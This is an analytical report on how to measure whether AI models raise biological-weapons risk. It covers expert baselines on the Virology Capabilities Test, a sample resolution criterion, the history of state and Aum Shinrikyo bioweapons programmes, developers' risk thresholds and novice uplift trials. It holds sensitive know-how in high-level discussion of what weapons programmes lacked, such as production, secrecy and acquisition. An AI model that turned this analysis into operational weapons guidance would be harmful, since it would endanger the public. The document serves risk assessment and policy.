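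Testing a claim about the top of the profession takes far more people. To show with 95% confidence that an AI is better than 95% of experts, it would have to outscore all 59 of 59 experts tested, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If it lost to one expert, it would have to outscore 92 of 93. None of the biology baselines described so far has that many people.

Cost is a weaker excuse for a large company than for a nonprofit. If 60 virologists each answered 40 questions at an average of 22.5 minutes per question, they would need 900 hours in total. That would cost $36,000 at $40 an hour, roughly what Liu and colleagues paid, or $180,000 at $200 an hour, the rate in McCaslin and colleagues' invented example. A leading AI developer could easily afford either.

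A small sample of experts is less of a problem when few such experts exist. The intervals above are for samples from a large population. If only 20 people in the world work on a subject and 15 of them take the test, the only uncertainty from sampling people is how the other five would have done. To account for this, testers would have to publish an estimate of how many such specialists exist, which they rarely do.

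Developers can describe the people who answered their questions without revealing the questions. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, gives the experts' degrees, fields and countries and describes how it matched people to questions. Its percentages fit a group of 39, which would mean 19 biologists, 13 chemists and seven physicists. These details let readers see that a claim about physicists would depend on very few people. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM allows a developer to share it with an independent organisation that vouches for it in the report.

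### A specimen resolution criterion

Current models already outscore every expert who took the VCT, so this example uses a hypothetical, harder successor with 300 questions: "Will an AI model outscore at least 80% of specialist virologists on the successor test by December 31, 2028?"

| Field | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test | The first published edition, with all 300 questions, including those with images |
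| Group | People with a doctorate in virology and at least five years of laboratory work, some of it in the past two years, who neither wrote nor reviewed any questions |
| Specialty match | Each expert lists methods they have used for at least two years and answers 40 questions about them. The AI's score for the comparison comes from the same 40 questions |
| Time | Up to 30 minutes per question for experts and AI |
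| Resources | Web search and reference works for both, with a block on pages that contain the questions. Experts may not consult AI or colleagues |
| Pay | An hourly rate plus a bonus for high scores |
| Scoring | All-or-nothing. The AI's score is its average over ten runs, and refusals count as wrong answers. A tie counts as a loss for the AI |
| Statistic | The share of experts whom the AI outscores |
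| Minimum sample | 60 experts |
| Margin of error | The lower end of the exact 95% interval must be above 80% |
| Baseline | Frozen: the first one that meets these rules counts, and later ones don't |
| Date | The day when someone publishes both the human and the AI results |
| Judge | A panel of three people, named in advance, with no financial ties to an AI developer or to the test's makers |
| Fallback | If no baseline has 60 experts by the deadline, the panel uses the largest with at least 30 and applies the same margin. If there is none, the question is void |

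Without the fallback, a question can resolve "no" merely because nobody paid for a baseline. Forecasters would then be predicting the budgets of testing organisations as much as the progress of AI. Voiding the question avoids this, but some forecasters' work will be wasted.

The rule about the margin of error is the most debatable choice. With 60 experts, the AI must outscore 55 of them, or 92%, for the interval to lie entirely above 80%. With the fallback sample of 30, it must outscore 29. The rule guards against a "yes" that is due to luck, but it produces many false negatives. An AI that could outscore 90% of all specialist virologists would reach 55 out of 60 only about 44% of the time. Forecasters who consider both errors equally bad could drop the margin and require 48 out of 60, which is exactly 80%.

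For a company deciding when to add safeguards, failing to notice that its model outscores 80% of specialists is more dangerous than a false alarm. The company could reverse the rule and add safeguards as soon as the results no longer rule out that the model has reached that level. With 60 experts, that would happen when the model outscored 42 of them.

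## What expertise a weapons developer would need

Specialist virologists may be the wrong baseline for judging whether an AI raises the risk of biological weapons, even if a resolution criterion can establish whether it outscores them. In the 1990s, a man with doctoral training in virology led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. The cult also had a physician among its senior members and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but it never produced a working biological weapon.

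### What past programmes lacked

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that their programmes had much more trouble using materials and equipment than getting them. Her figures are in the table.

| Programme | Duration | Estimated cost | Result |
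|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several weapons, but only exploratory work on engineered pathogens |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective weapons |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | No working weapon |

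The costs come from different decades, so they are only roughly comparable, but the programme with by far the most money and time got furthest. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities in that programme and nearly 50 other institutes and production sites, which worked under the cover of civilian bodies such as the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Health.

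Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in her 2012 article *Barriers to bioweapons* that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee success, even in the Soviet and American programmes. Her clearest example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which she describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not produce it until a team of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to the site and to what the local staff knew then took three more years. The factory took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original design.

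Stepnogorsk had enough biologists and paperwork, but its staff lacked colleagues who had done this particular job before, and they needed people who could turn a laboratory result into an industrial product. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that each stage of a programme (research, production, testing and delivery) requires different skills. Both the American and the Soviet programmes lost work at intermediate stages, after the research had succeeded.

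A programme therefore needs production engineers, technicians, testers and buyers as well as research scientists. It also needs managers who can make sure that each group's work is useful to the next. The Iraqi programme had to coordinate about a hundred people, and the Soviet programme had to coordinate thousands.

Continuity matters because skills fade without practice, and a team that breaks up loses whatever its members could only do together. Secrecy makes both problems worse. People who aren't allowed to talk to each other learn slowly, and a group that fears discovery may stop work, move its equipment or destroy its records. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that this happened in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo, sometimes just because an inspection was due. Export controls also force a covert buyer to take equipment from whoever will sell it, and the buyer may end up with parts that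 don't fit together.

This history is strong evidence that a weapons programme takes more than virologists, but weaker evidence about what a small group would need today. Most of these programmes were meant to arm militaries, which requires large-scale production, while the forecasts in earlier sections concern epidemics. A group trying to start an epidemic might need less production and a smaller organisation, though it would still need laboratory skill and secrecy.

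### Aum Shinrikyo's virologist

Most of what outsiders know about the cult's programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team, which interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them in prison. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about biological weapons before.

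Seiichi Endo, the head of the programme, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before his doctoral work in virology, but the cult chose to work with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, at the study's launch, stressed that Endo was no bacteriologist and that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". An expert baseline of people like Endo would have been a poor guide to the programme's chances, because he might have done well on questions matched to his specialty and still have been unsuited to the work.

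A language model doesn't have Endo's problem in the same form, because it can answer questions about bacteria as well as viruses. This is a reason to think an AI that matches virologists could be more useful to a group like Aum than another virologist would have been. But it could not have given Endo the feel for the work that Danzig describes.

The cult was also poorly organised. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, and senior leaders drove the trucks. This kept the secret among a few people, but the people reporting on a project also had a stake in it. CNAS reports that leaders often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. In 1990, after the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about.

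Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, which could suggest that mass-casualty terrorism with biological weapons is very hard. Bleek is more cautious, because he thinks the cult's bungling explains its failure about as well as the inherent difficulty does, and a later group might bungle less. He also calls the failure overdetermined, because the cult would probably have failed at a later stage if it had got past the earlier ones. That makes it impossible to say which missing expert would have changed the outcome.

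The cult, however, returned to biological weapons several times after its failures, and it did make a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill 20 people in two attacks. "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error," the study concludes, in a passage quoted by Fox News. The VCT measures the ability to give advice on why an attempt failed, which is most useful to people who keep trying.

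### Can tacit knowledge be put into words?

Many of these arguments depend on tacit knowledge. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Adalja (2015) credits Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of weapons programmes, with identifying the importance of tacit knowledge for biological weapons. In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people have traditionally learned almost by apprenticeship, and says that having the recipe doesn't mean you can bake a soufflé.

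The term covers several different things, and they matter differently for AI:

- **Tips that nobody has published.** A scientist could explain these to a colleague, but has never had a reason to write them down.
- **Personal skill.** Some of it is manual, which Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge. People may not even notice what they are doing right.
- **Communal knowledge.** A team can do something together that no member could do or fully explain alone.
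- **Organisational knowledge.** An institution has habits and ways of working that help its staff to learn, or get in their way.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that much of this knowledge can be put into words, and that safety assessments have relied too heavily on assuming that it can't. The VCT supports them on the first kind of knowledge, because answers that fit on a list of statements can be put into words.

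Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk, but she objects that analysts treat this kind as if it were all tacit knowledge. She also argues that people without training can't tell good advice from bad, so they can't use an AI's troubleshooting safely. This still seems to be a real problem, since GPT-6 Astra made at least one mistake on about 42% of the VCT questions it answered in SecureBio's run, and a beginner would not know which ones. A working virologist would be wrong more often, though, and people often learn from fallible supervisors, finding out which advice was bad when the experiment fails again.

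Brent and McKelvey also point to people who completed difficult technical projects without formal training, including the Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik, who made his own explosives in 2011. His success with explosives is weak evidence that written instructions would be enough in biology. Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium he wrote about or the ability to produce it. Comparing Aum's chemical and biological programmes, Danzig says that a trained person can largely follow a recipe in chemistry but needs experience to work with living organisms.

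Stepnogorsk looks like a better test, but it is also inconclusive. The factory had written instructions, and the designers who came to help could also answer questions and show people what to do. A good enough AI might have done part of the designers' job if they supplied what the instructions lacked mostly by talking, but not if they did so by demonstration. The published account doesn't separate the two. An AI would also have lacked whatever the designers knew from unpublished secret work.

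Brent and McKelvey's argument seems weakest on personal skill. Even so, every virologist started without this skill and acquired it through practice, so the barrier for a beginner is mainly time, equipment and feedback. An AI that explains each failure might shorten the practice without replacing it.

### What the VCT covers and what it omits

The table compares the kinds of expertise that past programmes needed with what the VCT tests. Its last column is a judgement about whether more written questions could test the expertise that the VCT leaves out.

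| Expertise | In the VCT? | Could written questions test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing failed experiments | Yes | Already do |
| Manual skill | No | No, people have to do the work |
| Production beyond the laboratory | No | The knowledge, but not the ability to carry it out |
| Making specialists' work fit together | No | Only partly, since the problems emerge over months |
| Management and continuity | No | Plans, but not whether people would follow them |
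| Acquiring equipment and materials | No | Knowledge of the obstacles, but not success in overcoming them |
| Secrecy | No | Hardly, because it depends on how people behave under pressure |

The VCT fully covers only one row, a small part of the expertise a weapons developer would need. OpenAI assumes that learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. If that is correct, the row is an important one.

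OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting already covers all five stages into which the company divides the creation of a biological threat. The questions about tacit knowledge are meant to be so obscure that an outsider would have to track down the people who wrote the relevant papers or know people in the field. Such a test can show that a model knows things about production as well as research that usually only insiders know, but not that anyone could act on that knowledge.

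Adding detailed questions on production, acquisition and secrecy would make the test a kind of manual, so testers would have to keep the questions private, as OpenAI does with its set. Outsiders then could not check whether the questions were any good. A better test of weapons expertise is therefore likely to be harder to use in a public forecasting question.

Adding more questions to a test would not make it measure manual skill, teamwork or secrecy. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill. They note that virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat it as important but don't put it ahead of other obstacles. One of these is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests barely assess this obstacle. But many people already work in such laboratories, and for them neither manual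 skill nor equipment would be the main obstacle.

George Mason University (2024), summarising an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, adds that even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents doesn't easily turn into weapons expertise. This can be true even if SecureBio is right that good troubleshooting advice applies equally well to benign and worrying methods. A single laboratory technique may work much the same way whatever its purpose, so advice about it applies to both. But a weapons programme also includes tasks with no close civilian equivalent, and a test of ordinary virology doesn't measure the ability to do those.

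### How many steps the AI would have to help with

Who would use the advice also matters. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which must succeed. In the model, powerful actors, such as states, are rarer than weak ones, such as lone individuals, but much more likely to succeed at each step. The model implies that a powerful actor would probably be responsible for any attack that did happen, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

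Suppose, for example, that 10,000 individuals each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, and ten organisations each have an 80% chance. If each tries a chain of *k* steps once, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.1ᵏ among the individuals and 10 × 0.8ᵏ among the organisations.

| Steps | Successes by individuals | Successes by organisations | Individuals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
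| 2 | 100 | 6.4 | 94% |
| 3 | 10 | 5.1 | 66% |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.4% |

If the chain has six steps and AI makes individuals as good as organisations at one of them, individuals' expected successes rise eightfold, from 0.01 to 0.08, but organisations still account for 97% of the total. If AI did the same for three steps, individuals' expected successes would rise to about five, or two-thirds of the total. In the one-step case, people who agree about what the AI can do will still disagree about whether it is alarming if some look only at the eightfold rise and others look at the total.

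When some steps are harder than others, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step mainly limits an actor. If someone has a 50% chance of completing each of five steps and a 1% chance of completing the sixth, help that makes one of the easier steps certain doubles their overall chance, while help that raises the hardest step to 50% multiplies it by 50. A virology score therefore matters a great deal if the hardest step is troubleshooting, but rather little if it is building an organisation in secret.

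Real actors can also try again, as Aum did. Someone with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If better advice raised the chance to 20%, five attempts would give about the same odds. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is generous, because people who don't understand why they failed tend to fail the same way again. This is another reason to take troubleshooting seriously, even if it is only one step of several.

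AI Frontiers counts a few hundred virologists from top programmes and argues that if hundreds of millions of people could get the same skills from AI, the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude. This argument holds only if access to the AI amounts to having the skills, and the number of people who already have them is disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. If 300 million people used AI and it gave the full ability to one in 100,000 of them, 3,000 more people would have it. That is ten times the existing number if there are 300 experts now, but a tenth of it if there are 30,000.

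### The case that the tests rest on weak threat models

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and which obstacle the AI would remove for them. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research on two threat models: language models giving people information and helping them plan, and specialised AI tools helping scientists design new biological agents. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk. The better-designed planning trials had found no statistically significant advantage from language models over the internet alone.

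Their main complaint is that information is only an early requirement, and that nobody had shown how better access to it changed the odds of success at later stages, where people need laboratories, materials and practical skill. They therefore called for "whole-chain risk analysis", which would consider how AI affects every stage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, arguing from history, similarly wants researchers to observe what scientists can actually do with AI, what goes wrong and how they fix it.

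The complaint still applies to any argument that infers a weapons risk directly from a VCT score. But Peppin and colleagues wrote before the VCT came out, and some of their evidence is now out of date. They mentioned troubleshooting as another way AI might help, and noted that few empirical studies had examined it. The VCT partly filled that gap within months. They also advised regulators to concentrate on models made for biology rather than general-purpose ones, and thought language models without specialised biological data or abilities were unlikely to present a risk. The following April, o3, a general-purpose model, outscored nearly all the virologists who took the VCT.

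Testing the whole chain is also impossible, because it would mean making a weapon. Researchers can only test the links separately, with harmless substitutes, and then judge how they fit together. Rejecting every partial test would leave policymakers with no evidence until an attack happened. Peppin and colleagues don't reject them all, and they write that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk.

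### Why a low score says more than a high one

Ho and Berg compared the three public tests that AI developers reported most often in early 2025. They judged the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than the other two.

| Test | What it asks | Ho and Berg's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | How to solve practical problems in virology experiments | Success on written questions may not carry over to real work |
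| LAB-Bench | General research tasks, such as finding an error in a procedure | Its makers didn't design it to measure risk, and a real user could look up the correct procedure |
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | Hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, among other fields | The questions resemble a science quiz |

AI Frontiers reports that o1 scored about 87% on the WMDP, against 60% for human experts, but acknowledges that one could doubt the practical value of this result because the questions focus on theory. AI Frontiers considers the VCT a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology because its questions come from practical work.

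Ho and Berg don't think that even the VCT escapes the general problem that a low score is reassuring and a high one ambiguous. This asymmetry makes sense if the skill on the test is necessary for doing harm but not sufficient. Suppose that before the test there is a 20% chance that a model could give a novice dangerous help. Suppose too that 95% of dangerous models would get a high score, but so would 60% of harmless ones. Then a high score raises the chance that the model is dangerous only to

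(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%,

while a low score reduces it to about 3%. The invented figures matter less than the gap between the 95% and the 60%. If hardly any harmless model could get a high score, a high score would be very informative too.

Low VCT scores also offer only limited reassurance. A model may score badly because it refuses to answer, or because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. A low score in virology is also weak evidence of how useful a model would be for work with bacteria, which is what Aum attempted, or for running an organisation. The best models now score far above the expert average, so the test can offer this reassurance only about weaker ones.

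### What the companies' thresholds ask

OpenAI and Anthropic each require stronger safeguards at two levels of biological risk. The lower level concerns people with little training, and the higher level concerns experts.

| Threshold | Whom the AI helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Create known severe threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the AI can do all the engineering itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
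| Anthropic, lower | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain known weapons and use them |
| Anthropic, higher (2025 wording) | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Develop weapons substantially better or faster, for example by designing new ones |

In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical. Anthropic, which made a similar distinction, treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

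All four definitions concern what a person could do with the AI's help, and none mentions matching virologists. An expert baseline instead compares the AI with a person working without it. A model could outscore every virologist without enabling a novice to make a weapon, if the novice can't carry out its advice. A novice could also get significant help from a model that scores below most virologists. A model that only equals experts adds little in their own specialty but may help them considerably outside it.

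OpenAI uses the expert scores only as evidence. It has four tests for the High threshold and compares the model's result on each with a human expert baseline.

| Test | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA, written version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

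Astra passed three of the four marks, one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as successes. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it first applied the safeguards for its lower threshold to Claude Opus 4. It said it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, but did not claim to have shown that the risk existed. Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified, though they consider the evidence that AI can help amateurs make biological weapons far from strong.

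OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical threshold ask the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, and none of them uses human scores. Three use unpublished data. OpenAI set the pass marks through internal discussion and advice from outside experts, 14 of whom it surveyed for the three newest tests. For one test it also used a statistical baseline. Astra fell short of all four marks. OpenAI calls the marks preliminary and expects to change them, so anyone forecasting when it will declare a model Critical should follow those revisions more closely than any comparison with virologists.

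## What happens when people work with expert-level AI

Researchers measure how much an AI helps the people who use it by giving two groups the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Researchers call the difference in results uplift, which expert baselines don't measure. Anthropic argues that the internet is the right comparison because it is the help people can already get most easily.

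Untrained people using an AI that outscores virologists perform roughly like virologists on written questions. The AI has helped them much less in the laboratory, so expert-level scores don't reliably predict what people can do with an AI.

### Novices on written questions

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices, people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, took the question-and-answer tests. They alternated between using AI and using only the internet, so an unusually clever or careful participant raised both averages. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long task, with or without AI. Those with AI could choose among several leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

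On the VCT, the novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, they averaged 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. The table compares the novices who had AI with experts who had only the internet.

| Test | Experts | Novices with AI | Who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.2% | 27.7% | Novices, by 5.5 points |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 41.3% | Novices, by 10.3 points |
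| Molecular biology | 32.5% | 25.3% | Experts, by 7.2 points |

In molecular biology, the experts stayed ahead of the novices who used AI, even though the best model outscored the experts. By itself, the model scored 49.2% on the test, almost twice the novices' score.

The comparison with experts is less certain than the comparison between novices with and without AI. The novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, at least three times as long as the experts, and on most tests their scores with AI kept rising as they worked. The samples were also small. The VCT score of 27.7% comes from at most 120 answers, two for each of 60 questions, so its margin of error is at least eight points. That is more than the novices' lead over the experts, but much less than the gap between 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, so there is little doubt that AI helped.

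Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. A person who copied o3's answers to the whole VCT would have scored about 44%, compared with 27.7% for the novices, who had several models to choose from. One likely reason is that the novices relied on the models too little. About 83% of the people with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Novices who distrust a correct answer and replace it with a guess lower their scores. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred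 more to the models tended to score higher.

But deferring to AI is riskier in a laboratory, where a confident mistake can waste a week, than on a test, where it loses one question. When novices with AI reported complete confidence in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

Novices with AI did outscore the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, by 27.8% to 21.1%. However, AI didn't help novices on a long virology planning task. They scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Both groups had received the scientific paper the task was based on, which probably removed much of the AI's advantage in finding information. The size of the uplift therefore depends on what information people without AI already have.

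### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with almost no laboratory experience who spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to teach themselves laboratory work, four hours a day, five days a week. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques.

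All participants first took safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

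Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants did them as separate exercises with harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The counts for single tasks are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

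| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

On the main measure, one more person succeeded without AI than with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is far from the large advantage for AI that the organisers assumed when they chose the trial's size. They had assumed that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it.

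AI helped most with growing cells. The gap of almost 14 points on that task falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but meets it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. No other task showed a significant difference in success.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference. A threefold improvement looks unlikely, whereas novices' scores on the VCT had risen more than fivefold.

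The group with AI also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step except the final one in assembling DNA. People who get further in eight weeks might finish in 12, so a longer trial could have found more uplift, but nobody has tested this.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the main measure. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

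### Why good answers did not become good results

The AI in this trial compared well with expert baselines. Participants could use o3, which had outscored 34 of the 36 virologists on the VCT, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and, from its release in August, GPT-5. The organisers also arranged for the filters against dangerous biology requests to be switched off, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result.

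Assembling DNA seems to have been the main obstacle. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so everyone who produced it had completed two of the three core tasks. Fourteen people with AI and nine without got that far. Only four of the 14 also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine. AI may have helped more people complete the other two tasks, but they still got stuck on assembling DNA. The numbers are too small to be sure, but they fit what Hong and colleagues saw in the chat logs, where the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

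Questions written by experts are also easier for an AI to answer than questions from beginners. A VCT question gives the important details in technical language, while a beginner may not notice a problem or may leave out the detail that would explain it. Two-fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people learned some of the tacit knowledge best by watching someone else do the work.

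In the group with AI, people who used it heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Their belief that it was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Better training might make AI more helpful, and so might better models, which could prompt users for missing details or correct a beginner who has misunderstood the problem. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

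### Smaller trials and the missing experts

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave slightly more encouraging results for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten employees with no laboratory experience who tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common exercise that took about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without it.

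Even the larger gap, on the first attempt, could easily be luck. If the four successes had been randomly distributed among the ten people, the AI group would have had three or more about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that studies like theirs should focus on how AI helps or fails people rather than on statistical significance. Even a very small sample can provide useful details of this kind. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

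Anthropic had also run a small laboratory study. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the study found no evidence of uplift and that everyone, including the people with only the internet, did surprisingly well. An easy task can hide uplift because AI has little room to improve the result when nearly everyone succeeds without it. A very hard task can also hide uplift in a small trial, since there are too few successes to compare if nearly everyone fails even with AI.

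All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier. AI has improved since then, and there seems to be no published repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models that passed an expert baseline in 2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but weaker evidence about what novices could do with AI now.

None of the three trials had a group of experts do the same laboratory tasks, so they can't show whether a novice with AI matches an expert at the bench, or how far short the novice falls. Working biologists would presumably do far better than 5.2% on the core tasks, but perhaps not all of them would finish, since the protocols proved harder for novices than the organisers had expected after consulting experts. The nearest thing to an expert baseline in the Active Site trial is the pass mark for producing the virus. Before they knew which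 participants had used AI, the organisers lowered it to match what their own staff could achieve. This makes the pass mark realistic, but it doesn't show how often an expert would reach it.

### PhD biologists who plan with AI

People with a biology degree may be able to use AI advice that a novice would misunderstand. Anthropic has tested this with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefence, but it asked them only to plan the work, not to carry it out.

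Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for making a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
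| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than six others who had only the internet. But even the best plan had two critical failures, so none would have worked. The model alone did about as well as the biologists who used it, as some models had done with the novices' written questions. The groups were small, and those with Opus 4.5 had four days to use their 16 hours while the others had three. This may be one reason people did worse with the newer Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

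The average number of critical failures per plan can fall a lot before any plan succeeds. If each of the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, about one plan in 3,700 would have none at an average of 6.6, and about one in 140 at an average of 4.3. Anthropic had said that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, but even at 1.8 only about 15% of plans would have no critical failures. Real mistakes cluster in the weaker plans, so more plans would probably succeed than this calculation implies.

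Anthropic also gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to devise a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Specialists in virology or weapons defence working with the model, however, could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. This is one of the few comparisons with experts in these trials, and it suggests that the model did not replace specialist knowledge. The same model scored 57.4% on the VCT, more than two and a half times the expert average.

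Several of the specialists thought the model helped most in the subjects its user knew least about. One warned that this impression could be partly an illusion, since people are worst at spotting errors in subjects they don't know. The warning applies to any study that asks participants how useful they found an AI.

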